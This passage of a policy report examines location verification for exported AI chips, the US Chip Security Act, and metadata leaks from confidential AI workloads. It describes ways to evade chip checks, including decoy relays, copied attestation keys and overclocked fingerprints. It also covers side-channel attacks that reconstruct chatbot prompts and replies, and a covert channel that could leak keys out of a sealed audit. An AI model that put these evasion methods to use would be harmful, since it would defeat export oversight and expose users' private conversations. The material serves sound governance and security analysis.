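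An attacker can also target the landmarks. IAPS cites research by Jiang and colleagues in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted the estimated position by about 700 kilometres. Landmarks inside a rival country would give smaller circles around its chips, but that country's agents could also reach those landmarks more easily.

### Why the nearest landmark matters most

The distance to the nearest landmarks limits how precisely a chip can be located. Even with a perfect connection, a landmark 300 kilometres from a chip can't show that the chip is within 200 kilometres of it. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, from June 2026, tested location checks based on signal delay on GPUs rented from cloud providers. For each GPU, the researchers checked whether the measurements were consistent with the site the provider claimed, and with a list of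 false sites around the world.

| Test | Landmarks used | Smallest circle (radius) | Distance from the claimed site | False sites rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test, in Sofia | 30 of 48 | 3,168 km | Not given | 9 of 11 |
| B200 | 168 | 79 km | Within 44 km | 11 of 11 |
| V100, an older NVIDIA GPU | 167 | 298 km | Within 270 km | 11 of 11 |

In the first test, the rented machine contacted the landmarks itself. The smallest circle, from a reply that took about 32 milliseconds, covers most of Europe. The count of 9 out of 11 seems to be a mistake, because the 11 places listed include Sofia, the claimed site. The test rejected nine of the ten false sites and wrongly accepted only Reykjavik, which the researchers had to rule out with other evidence, such as which company ran the network.

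For the B200, the researchers timed connections to the rented machine from 169 devices in RIPE Atlas, a public network of small measuring devices in known places. One device recorded a reply in under a millisecond, but its registered location was too far away for that to be physically possible, so they discarded it. The nearest of the remaining devices got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds.

The V100 test used almost as many devices but was about six times less precise, because the nearest reliable device was farther away. Adding landmarks on other continents would have made little difference. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which campaigns for a US bill on location checks, gives the method's precision as about 50 miles (80 kilometres). The B200 result supports that figure, but the V100 result shows it doesn't hold everywhere.

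The false sites were also fairly easy to reject, since nearly all of those listed were thousands of kilometres away. A check near a border would be harder. As far as anyone knows, none of the providers was trying to deceive the researchers, so the tests measured precision, not resistance to cheating.

The number of landmarks a regulator needs depends on how precisely it must locate a chip. A very large circle is enough to show that a chip in Brazil isn't in China, so IAPS estimates that a few dozen landmarks would suffice to detect smuggling worldwide, most of them in East Asia, parts of Southeast Asia and Eastern Europe. Locating chips accurately takes more landmarks. According to the later *Location Verification for AI Chips*, Kohls and Diaz achieved a median error of under 100 kilometres in Europe with 80 landmarks, while another group needed 450 for similar precision in the US. AI Frontiers'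 *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) reports that fewer than 500 could give good accuracy around the world.

A landmark can also be in the same building as the chips. In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, US congressman Bill Foster describes a trusted electronic module that sends challenges to nearby GPUs, which sign them very quickly. At that range, a microsecond of delay corresponds to 100 metres. The verifier would have to make sure that nobody moved the module or tampered with it.

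### Making sure the right chip replies

A fast reply shows only that some device near the landmark answered. An owner could ship a GPU from Osaka to Shanghai and leave an ordinary computer in Osaka to reply in its place. The reply must therefore contain something that only the registered GPU can produce, such as a nonce signed with its attestation key.

The computer in Osaka can't produce that signature. It could relay the nonce to the GPU in Shanghai and return the signed answer, but the round trip would take at least 13.6 milliseconds over fibre. The landmark would then calculate a distance of at least 1,360 kilometres, just as if it had contacted Shanghai directly. When the reply is both signed and timed, a relay therefore can't make the GPU seem closer than it is, as long as the key stays in the GPU.

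GPUs normally rely on a CPU to handle network messages. The later *Location Verification for AI Chips* warns that the CPU must be able to pass on the GPU's signed messages but not produce them. Otherwise, the owner could move the GPU and leave the CPU where it was. Some newer products put the two chips in one unit, which limits how far apart they can be.

An owner who can copy a chip's key onto another device can defeat the check. O'Gara and colleagues explain that the other device can answer from the permitted country while the real chip runs elsewhere. James Petrie, a specialist in chip security, told AI Frontiers that NVIDIA's secret key is on the chip and very difficult to remove. However, Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that laboratory tools such as focused ion beams and laser scanning microscopes might extract it.

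Each GPU has its own key, so a smuggler with 10,000 GPUs would have to repeat the extraction 10,000 times. That may be too much trouble for a criminal network, but a government might still think it worthwhile, particularly if its engineers found an easier method. Rezabek and colleagues match the processor's report with one from the data centre's own security chip, so that the check doesn't rely on the processor's key alone, but the verifier then has to trust the data centre's operator.

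### Recognising a GPU by its physical quirks

Manufacturing leaves tiny differences between any two GPUs, even of the same model. A verifier could use these differences as a fingerprint in place of a key. An owner can't read them out and load them onto another chip, but might be able to simulate them.

The June 2026 cloud study mapped GPUs by timing how long their processors take to reach memory. A GPU contains many small processors, each at a different distance from each part of the memory, and the researchers' program measured the delay for every combination. On an RTX 5090, a consumer GPU, the map hardly changed during six hours of heavy use. A similar map also revealed the type of chip. On a B200, which consists of two pieces of silicon, the processors split into two groups of 74, and reaching memory on the other piece took about 30 clock cycles longer. A V100 showed no such split.

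The program could always tell the RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000. But these are different models with different numbers of processors, so the result doesn't show that the map can distinguish two GPUs of the same model. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* acknowledges this and relies on earlier research for that claim.

It also argues that the fingerprint solves the relay problem, because a proxy in another place couldn't reproduce the registered chip's map. The B200 test doesn't establish this, since the measuring devices timed a network connection to the host machine and the GPU wasn't involved. The certificate combines the timings and the map under one set of hashes, which stops anyone from changing either result later. But it doesn't show that the machine that answered contained the GPU that produced the map.

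In May 2026, Tee and Happel designed a fingerprint that the GPU would have to produce as part of its timed reply. Their program makes the GPU's processors race to increase a shared counter. The order in which they reach it differs slightly from chip to chip, and the program records that order over many rounds. A seed from the verifier determines which threads take part and how long each waits, so a new seed gives a new fingerprint. Otherwise, an owner could record one fingerprint and replay it after moving the chip.

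The verifier would register each GPU before its sale by running the program with many secret seeds and storing the results. Later it would send one of those seeds and compare the new fingerprint *F* with the stored fingerprint *G* by adding up the differences:

*D* = Σ|*F*ᵢ − *G*ᵢ|.

Tee and Happel tested this on 24 rented H200 GPUs. They ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, using eight runs for registration and two for verification. With a single verification run, the closest stored fingerprint belonged to the right GPU 98.8% of the time. When they used the better match from two runs, they identified the right GPU every time (95% confidence interval: 98.5% to 100%).

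Those figures come from choosing among 24 registered GPUs. A decoy may not be registered, so a verifier that suspects one has to decide how close a match must be to accept it. The re-identification figures don't measure how often that decision would be wrong. Tee and Happel say researchers still need to test more GPUs and seeds, and to find out whether the fingerprints survive transport, restarts and temperature changes.

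Registration could also take a long time. A verifier that wanted a fresh seed every day for five years would need 1,825 seeds. At eight runs per seed and 2.9 seconds per run, that comes to almost 12 hours of testing for each GPU.

The 2.9-second run time is an even bigger problem for checking location. The fingerprint reaches the verifier after the signal's travel time plus the run time, so the verifier has to know the run time very accurately. An owner who makes the program 0.1% faster saves 2.9 milliseconds, enough to move the chip about 290 kilometres farther away without delaying the reply. A 0.5% speedup would hide a move from Osaka to Shanghai. The owner might speed up the program by improving the code or by overclocking the chip (running it above its rated speed). Tee and Happel recognise this danger, but they don't report how much their run times varied. To keep the error below 100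 kilometres, the verifier would need to know the fastest possible run time to within a millisecond, or about one part in 2,900.

Checking location and identity separately wouldn't help. If a verifier timed a quick signed reply to establish the location and then requested a fingerprint to establish the identity, an owner with a copied key could have a decoy answer the first request and forward the second to the real GPU. Even from the other side of the world, forwarding over a direct fibre route would add only about 200 milliseconds, or 7% of the fingerprint's run time. The memory map has the same drawback, because a full map takes about 2.5 seconds.

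A fingerprint that took a millisecond would suit location checks much better. An owner who sped it up by 0.1% could hide only 100 metres of distance, and a 10% speedup would hide only 10 kilometres. Until somebody develops one, location checks depend on the secrecy of the attestation key. Tee and Happel also suggest keeping several fingerprinting programs in reserve, so that an owner who had learned to imitate one couldn't be sure of passing the next check.

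### Why not use GPS?

GPS can locate a receiver to within a few metres, far more precisely than signal delay can. But the receiver works out its own position from satellite signals and then reports it, so the verifier has to trust that the signals were real. Civilian GPS signals aren't encrypted, and IAPS cites researchers who built a device for about $200 that can fake them. In 2013 a team from the University of Texas at Austin used false signals to steer a yacht off course without its instruments detecting anything. The owner of a data centre could fake the signals more easily, because it could put a transmitter next to the server.

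GPS signals are also too weak to reach most chips inside data centres, and the chips have no antennas. Galileo, the European satellite system, can authenticate its signals, which makes them harder to forge. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an attacker might still record and replay genuine signals, so the chip would also need a secure clock nearby. Both their paper and the later *Location Verification for AI Chips* describe authenticated satellite signals as a possible addition for sites near borders, where timing may not be precise enough.

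Timing avoids these problems because a landmark uses its own clock instead of relying on the chip to report a position. It loses this advantage if the chip measures the delay. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus describes a chip that finds its position by timing replies from well-known Google servers. The owner of a private data centre could set up machines that impersonate those servers and reply within 5 milliseconds, and the chip would calculate that it was close to the real ones. The servers therefore have to sign their replies as well.

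An internet address is even less reliable, because an owner can route traffic through a computer in another country. Another idea in Semiconductor Engineering is for machines to check regularly that their neighbours are still there, so that the others would detect the removal of any one server. But this wouldn't reveal where the machines were, and an owner could move the whole group together.

### From prototype to routine checks

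Engineers have tried signal-delay checks on NVIDIA's H100. According to Transformer, the demonstration used Google cloud servers as landmarks, which suggests that a regulator wouldn't have to build its own network. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* calls the prototype rudimentary, and neither source reports how precisely it located the chips. NVIDIA has since developed its own optional version.

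The same guide, from September 2026, compares ten methods that the US could implement within about a year. It rates three as highly effective: signal delay, on-site inspections, and requests to return randomly chosen chips. Of these, it describes only signal delay as non-invasive. Its rating of signal delay seems generous against an owner who can extract keys, but reasonable against ordinary smugglers.

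Requiring a signed reply can catch some deceptions that would fool an inspector. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme included showing inspectors non-working replica servers, with copied serial-number labels, in place of servers already in China. A replica without a working GPU couldn't sign a nonce.

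A chip can reply only once it is installed and connected to a network, so signal delay can't detect diversion during shipping or storage. A smuggled chip may never reply, so the verifier needs a register of which chips should be replying and from where, and a rule for how long a chip may go without replying. High-security data centres may have no internet connection, which O'Gara and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. A change in an internet route can also cause a false alarm by making a chip seem to have moved. The later *Location Verification for AI Chips* proposes flagging a chip only if its replies stay suspicious for hours or days.

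The September 2026 guide recommends monitoring chips continuously by signal delay and following up anything unusual with a video or on-site inspection. Requests to return chips would help against copied keys. The owner might have 24 to 48 hours to send a chip with a particular serial number to the nearest US embassy, so an owner who had left only a decoy in the permitted country would have to get the real chip back in time. Embassy staff would need training to spot a different chip carrying the right label.

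## The Chip Security Act and the dispute over who checks location

Someone has to run the landmarks for a location check, keep the register of chips and decide what to do when a chip doesn't reply. The Chip Security Act would leave most of these decisions to the US Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces export controls. As of early December 2026, the act was close to passing Congress.

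### What the bill requires

The most detailed recent text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Bill Huizenga, the Chip Security Act's sponsor, offered in June as an addition to the annual defence bill. The amendment covers data-centre AI chips that are exported or change hands abroad. Each chip would need a "chip security mechanism" that reliably shows whether someone has illegally diverted it to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or to any other country that the Commerce Department names.

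Commerce could accept periodic inspections or stocktakes at the approved site. It could also accept periodic "attestations", meaning here a company's own assurance, not a signed report from a chip. A US company would have to confirm that all its chips are accounted for and certify that it controls them securely, including during repair and disposal. Commerce could also accept signal-delay checks through a trusted landmark server, or approve other methods it finds convincing. Because the rules may vary by region and by company, an American cloud provider in Malaysia might only have to vouch for its chips, while a local competitor might have to put its chips through signal-delay checks.

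The table shows the deadlines if the president signed the act on 31 December 2026.

| Latest date | What Commerce would do |
|---|---|
| July 2027 | Recommend mechanisms to Congress |
| September 2027 | Propose regulations |
| December 2027 | Issue the final rule and require the mechanisms |
| December 2028 | Finish a first assessment of stronger mechanisms |
| December 2030 | Require stronger mechanisms, if it chooses to |

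The original bill was faster and stricter than its proposed replacement. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave Commerce 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip. Two months later, the House's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) listed inspections and company assurances as alternatives to signal-delay checks.

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) criticises the version of the bill that a House committee approved in March 2026. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that the "periodic" inspections needn't be random or at short notice, so an owner could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive.

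The June text is weaker still. The March version required the mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable", but the June version requires them only to the extent that Commerce recommends. The March version also required the final rule to make companies report chips that failed a check, whereas under the June version the rule "may include" such a duty. If Commerce includes it, companies would have to tell BIS whenever a mechanism still fails, after a reasonable time for repairs, to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. A slow or missing reply would count as such a failure.

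### From committee to the defence bill

Huizenga, a Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025 with the Democrat Bill Foster and six other House members. Senator Tom Cotton leads the Senate version, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill as a way to make smuggling harder.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors brought charges in the Super Micro smuggling case. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* gives the vote as 42–0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast argued that a country exporting advanced chips needs confidence that the Chinese military won't get them.

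Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for more than 50 years. By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the act (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

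*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the Chip Security Act and two related bills, one that would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and one that would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. But negotiators had not released the final text by 4 December, so its terms may differ from the June version. Congress also still had to vote on it.

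### Tracking and kill switches

In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to discuss "serious security issues" with its H20 chips. According to a news report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator said unnamed US AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. Transformer suggests that the US bill had fuelled Chinese concerns.

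NVIDIA replied that its chips contain no backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and argued that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". This distinction is reasonable for optional software, but it would be weaker if the law required the software. An owner might still be able to switch the location software off, but the chip would then fail its check.

As the regulator alleged, location software does track a chip, at least roughly, whenever the chip responds to a landmark. But timing the response doesn't let anyone disable the chip, which was the regulator's other allegation.

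The June text states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. The text also doesn't direct Commerce to require a location mechanism that needs new hardware. That would reassure manufacturers, but the act couldn't then be used to order chips with better-protected keys for location checks.

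In the June text, the clause on kill switches limits only what this act directs Commerce to do, and another clause preserves Commerce's other export-control powers. Neither stops a manufacturer from adding a kill switch voluntarily. The text also rules out any requirement that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, but it doesn't mention backdoors or spyware by name. The CAIS Action Fund therefore overstates the protection when it says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches and bans backdoors and spyware.

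The bill also has no exception for chips that the US allows NVIDIA to sell to China. A Chinese company that bought such a chip legally might therefore have to accept American location checks. Beijing denounced the three export measures as a threat to global supply chains in July 2026, when US lawmakers moved to put them into the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

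### Whether the industry could comply

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The association and other trade groups had asked Congress in 2025 for a full review of feasibility and technical standards before legislating. The CAIS Action Fund objects that the groups want proof that the technology works on a global scale while opposing the deployment that could provide that proof.

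Foster says NVIDIA took a different view in private. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that NVIDIA's representatives responded to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. Foster is a sponsor of the bill, so his account alone doesn't settle the matter.

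However, NVIDIA's later actions support it. On 30 November the company announced that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the US would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its previously optional monitoring software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. It estimates their location partly from communication delays, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026).

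Location checks now appear feasible for customers who cooperate, but NVIDIA hasn't shown that its software can catch a customer who cheats. The company also hasn't said when the location-check requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to customers who refuse (Voltgrid News, *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*, 2026).

Critics also fear that tracking would drive foreign customers to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. The CAIS Action Fund expects the opposite, because a government that can check where chips are can safely let more countries buy them. The June text allows for both possibilities. Commerce could recommend looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms. It could also waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on US competitiveness and other export-control powers couldn't address the supply of foreign chips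 not covered by the rules.

People now disagree less about whether smuggling happens. In 2025 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, he acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with NVIDIA chips into China. The CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips in 2024, worth $5–7 billion.

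### What the CSET study recommends

*Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compares chip-location methods on four criteria: verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, published the paper in September 2026.

The researchers found that the most robust feasible system would combine centralised signal-delay checks with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. The delay checks can cover thousands of chips repeatedly but locate them only roughly. Inspectors can't visit every site each day, but they can establish exactly which building a chip is in. The researchers consider signal delay more robust than video inspections, requests to mail in chips, inventory software or other ways of finding a chip's position. They also expect it to cost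 less than inspections and scale better.

They call the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial". Transformer reports that IAPS estimates the firmware update might cost less than $1 million and that a network would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each. The servers would then cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total, excluding inspectors and staff to investigate failed checks.

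The researchers believe the shortcomings of location verification have received too little attention. According to Voltgrid News, CSET says signal delay can locate a chip to within about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, so it can't reliably tell nearby data centres apart. Even that accuracy requires a reply within about a third of a millisecond over fibre. CSET expects location checks to provide leads and make smuggling more expensive, not to stop it altogether.

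The study recommends letting companies choose their own methods during a trial period, after which BIS could require the best ones. It also recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be and reporting when it isn't there. If responsibility moved with each sale, a chip that had passed through three resellers might end up with nobody tracking it. Under the June text, Commerce decides which companies have to report.

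### Who would hold the records

CSET suggests that BIS, chip designers or trusted third parties could take this on. It recommends a third party certified by BIS for the landmark and reporting servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Chip designers have such a conflict because they earn money from every sale, including sales to buyers who later smuggle the chips. The table compares the three arrangements under the powers in the June text.

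| Who runs the checks | Records it would probably hold | Who could obtain them |
|---|---|---|
| BIS | Chip identities, intended locations and results of checks | The US government already has them |
| The chip designer | The same for its own chips, plus sales records and any monitoring data | Commerce, by demanding them |
| A certified third party | Chip identities, intended locations and results of checks | Commerce, through the act or the terms of certification |

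The CAIS Action Fund says the data would stay with companies unless they had a problem to report. But the June text would let Commerce keep a record of the location and current end user of every covered chip abroad. Commerce could also require anyone involved in a chip's design, sale, physical security, oversight or distribution to supply information for that record. Rehman thinks the record should be compulsory, partly because it could help verify a future treaty.

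A third party would therefore address the chip designer's conflict of interest, but not a foreign owner's distrust of the US government. For the owner, the main difference is how much other data the party checking location has. NVIDIA can combine location records with sales records and the hourly GPU-use data that Fleet Intelligence collects, whereas an independent operator wouldn't need either. NVIDIA hasn't said whether it will share Fleet Intelligence data with BIS beyond audits.

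The operator could also delete exact timings after each check and send BIS only the failures. It would still need the register of where each chip should be, which would be valuable to spies and thieves. Hoefer (2025) warns in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that a tracking system could reveal sensitive sites instead of protecting them.

Other governments may have a say too. The June text requires Commerce to work out how the rules would apply in countries whose laws restrict data sharing to protect privacy or require data to stay within their borders. A body certified by BIS would hardly count as independent in an agreement between rival states. Both sides would have to choose the operator and agree in advance which records either government could demand.

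### Where a chip is and who uses it

Even a perfectly accurate location check can't show who is using a chip. Hoefer gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that might serve a US company's regional customers or train a model for an intermediary with ties to China. In both cases, the chip is in the right place and takes the same time to reply to the check.

A separate US rule for this took effect on 19 November 2026. Overseas data centres now need a US licence to supply more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies headquartered in China, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027. If these are the points that US export rules normally use, the limit equals about 760 H100s, at about 15,800 points each.

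Suppose all 2,000 H100s in a Malaysian data centre respond to a nearby landmark on time, so the data centre passes its location check every day. If the data centre rents 1,000 of them without a licence to a company headquartered in Shenzhen, it breaks the remote-access rule, but the landmark's records look the same as before.

To check the rule, a regulator needs to know who the customers are and how much computing each one uses. NVIDIA has reportedly begun asking neoclouds for lists of their customers and each customer's capacity needs before it allocates chips. These lists reveal far more about a neocloud's business than the location of its chips does. They are also harder to verify, because a Chinese company could rent through a front company with headquarters elsewhere. A signed report from the hardware could show which program a customer ran, but not who owned the customer or paid the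 bill.

Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The system would check the licence before the chip could connect. Licensing could cover how a chip is used as well as where it is, but it would also let whoever controls the licences cut a chip off. That power is much closer to the remote shutdown the Chinese regulator alleged than anything in the Chip Security Act.

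## What leaks from a workload whose content is sealed

A chip gives clues about its workload when it draws power, fetches data from memory and exchanges messages with the outside world. These clues are metadata, meaning everything about a workload other than its content. Asad and Grunseid explain that confidential mode on NVIDIA's Blackwell servers encrypts the content (the weights, prompts and replies) in the CPU, on the link to the GPU, in the GPU's memory and on the links between GPUs. Most of the metadata stays visible.

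| Metadata | Who can observe it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Size and timing of network messages | The operator, internet providers, others on the same Wi-Fi | The topic of a conversation, or which model replied |
| Size and timing of transfers between CPU and GPU | The operator | When the GPU is active and roughly how much data it receives |
| Which parts of memory a program reads | The operator | In some systems, the text of prompts |
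| Delays in shared memory | Another customer on the same server | The length of a reply |
| Power draw and temperature | The operator, sometimes another customer | Whether a GPU is training a model, and what type of model it runs |
| Number of chips and length of a job | The operator | The amount of computing |

The number of chips and the length of a job can be enough to answer a legal question. If 10,000 GPUs each perform 400 trillion operations a second for 30 days, the total is

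10,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵,

just above the EU's threshold for training. A cloud operator can do this sum for any large customer, although it has to estimate how busy the GPUs were.

### Encrypted chatbot conversations

TLS, the encryption that protects most web traffic, hides the text of a message but adds only a small, constant amount to its length. Many chatbots send each token as soon as the model produces it, so somebody watching the connection can work out the length of each token and see the pauses between them. In 2024, Weiss and colleagues used the lengths to reconstruct parts of chatbots' replies. Running the model in a TEE doesn't prevent this, because the reply still has to travel to the user.

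In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) at Microsoft tried to infer the topic of a user's question from the same kind of traffic. They asked 28 models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, repeating each version 100 times, and mixed these with up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations using the sizes of the encrypted packets and the time between them, and tested the classifiers on wordings they hadn't seen.

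The researchers scored each classifier on how well it found the target conversations without raising false alarms. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%. Conversations with Google's Gemini models (82% to 84%) and Amazon's Nova models (71% to 78%) were among the hardest to identify. Packet sizes usually revealed more than timing did.

An observer looking for a rare topic can tolerate very few false alarms. McDonald and Bar Or considered a case where only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned money laundering. For 17 models, they projected that an observer could find a fifth of those conversations with no false alarms. This projection rests on a small sample. The published figures are consistent with a test set of about 2,300 unrelated conversations. In a set that size, a single false alarm would cut the projected precision to 10.5% for an observer who wanted to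 find half the targets, which is the figure reported for four of the models. The researchers advise a conservative reading. But they also found that the classifiers kept improving with more training data, and an observer who watches one person for months has many conversations to learn from.

The researchers notified the providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to act or never replied. All the results above predate the fixes. The researchers also tested three countermeasures, and the table shows how each changed a classifier's score for GPT-4o-mini.

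| Countermeasure | Score before | Score after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% | Some extra data |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Sending fake packets among the real ones | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Sending five tokens at a time removed most of the risk for most of the models the researchers tested. GPT-4o-mini was unusually hard to protect, and they couldn't identify why. OpenAI and Microsoft chose to add random text to responses, which McDonald and Bar Or think probably makes the attack impractical for now.

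Traffic can also show which model is replying. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 encrypted conversations with ten open models. Their classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy. It also sorted prompts into six categories, such as coding and summarising, with 76.7% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing. In a separate test on teams of AI agents, it identified which of ten kinds of task a team was doing with up to 90.7% accuracy, and could still detect the task from one agent's traffic alone.

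These figures come from conditions that favoured the observer. The classifier chose from a fixed list of models whose traffic it had been trained on, and each model answered the same 60 prompts 100 times. A real observer would meet unfamiliar models and prompts. Still, a customer with good reference recordings might be able to use the method to detect that a provider had switched models.

### Inside the server

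The server's operator can observe traffic that never reaches the network. On an H100 in confidential mode, Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the main contents of its commands to the GPU's control processor but leaves most of the metadata readable, so an operator can follow the commands' progress. They also timed transfers of 8 to 4,096 bytes. Size made little difference up to 256 bytes, but the largest transfers took much longer, so an operator might be able to work out a larger transfer's size from its timing. Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting the command metadata too, and either making all transfers take the same time or adding random delays. They don't estimate the overhead of these changes.

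Memory accesses can reveal the content itself. For example, a model's tokenizer looks up pieces of each prompt in large tables. Encryption hides the tables' contents from the operator, but not which entries the program reads. The tables stay in the same place while the program runs, so an operator who has worked out the layout can translate the sequence of reads back into text. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers used an attack called TDXRay to recover prompts from an Intel confidential virtual machine with more than 90% similarity to the originals.

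The standard defence is oblivious RAM, which shuffles the stored data and adds dummy reads so that the access pattern no longer depends on the text. A conventional version made the tokenizer about 19 times slower and tripled the average wait for the first word of a reply. Because the tables never change, Lee and colleagues could reduce the delay by keeping several shuffled copies and reshuffling the used ones while the others serve requests. With long prompts typical of commercial use, users waited no longer than without protection, but the system needs extra memory and processor time. The operator can still see the length of a prompt, though the service can hide the exact length by padding prompts to a few standard lengths.

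Techniques that save computation can create new leaks. Some serving software skips the parts of a model that a given token doesn't activate, so the weights it reads depend on the text. *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) showed that an operator who has a copy of the base model can use this to reconstruct both prompts and replies almost word for word. The monitoring slowed the model by 3.7% to 7.2%, which a user might not notice. The result applies to models running on CPUs with this optimisation. Switching it off would stop the leak but give up the saving, which one earlier study put at 32% of the computation for a model with 6.7 billion parameters.

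Another customer on the same server may also learn something, even when using a separate GPU. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, found that a language model on one GPU can slow down another GPU's access to the server's main memory. They used the length of these slowdowns to rank the model's replies by length almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99). They could also tell refusals from answers with up to 95.5% accuracy for models that refuse requests briefly.

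The method worked only when the model was constantly moving data to main memory, and even then it failed on about a third of fresh runs. A commercial serving system that moved data in short bursts leaked too little to be useful. The observer could do no better than guess when the two customers were on separate memory controllers, or when the model was made to use the same amount of memory at all times. Separate controllers, however, limit how a cloud provider can share out its servers.

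Song and colleagues also used the slowdowns to send messages at 20 bits a second with almost no errors. If this works from inside a TEE, malicious test code in a sealed audit could signal secrets to an accomplice on the next GPU. A 16-gigabyte model would take about 200 years to send, but a 256-bit decryption key would take 13 seconds. The developer should therefore insist on inspecting the test code or having no other customers on the server.

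### Power and heat

In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) studied what customers sharing a GPU could learn about each other's workloads. The GPU's sensors measure the whole card, and ordinary users can read them with NVIDIA's standard software. From two minutes of power and temperature readings, the researchers identified a model's family more than 89% of the time on average. Among the designs they tested, they also identified the number of layers and attention heads (components that relate tokens to each other) correctly every time. The models were small by current standards.

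NVIDIA replied that customers with sensitive workloads, including confidential computing, should have these readings disabled. Disabling them has almost no effect on speed, but engineers lose data they use to find faults. An operator can also still put a meter on the power cable.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded five-second samples of an H200 GPU's electrical current while it trained or ran 17 open language models, and during 25 other activities, including idling. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models it hadn't seen. Training was distinguishable mainly because the GPU updates the weights at the end of each step. The data came from a single GPU, so the method may work less well on others.

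### Recognising a model by its hash

A certificate can leak metadata without any special equipment. Suppose a company publishes a certified test score for a model it calls its own, and the certificate contains the hash of the weights, H(*m*) = 91bd (shortened to four characters). A rival downloads three popular open models and hashes them:

| File | Hash |
|---|---|
| Open model A | 3fa2 |
| Open model B | 91bd |
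| Open model C | c07e |

The rival now knows that the company is selling model B under another name. It could also recognise a standard compressed version by hashing the published files, but not a privately fine-tuned version.

A commitment with a random string *r*, often called a salt, prevents this, because the rival doesn't know *r*:

*c* = H(*r*, *m*) = e4d8.

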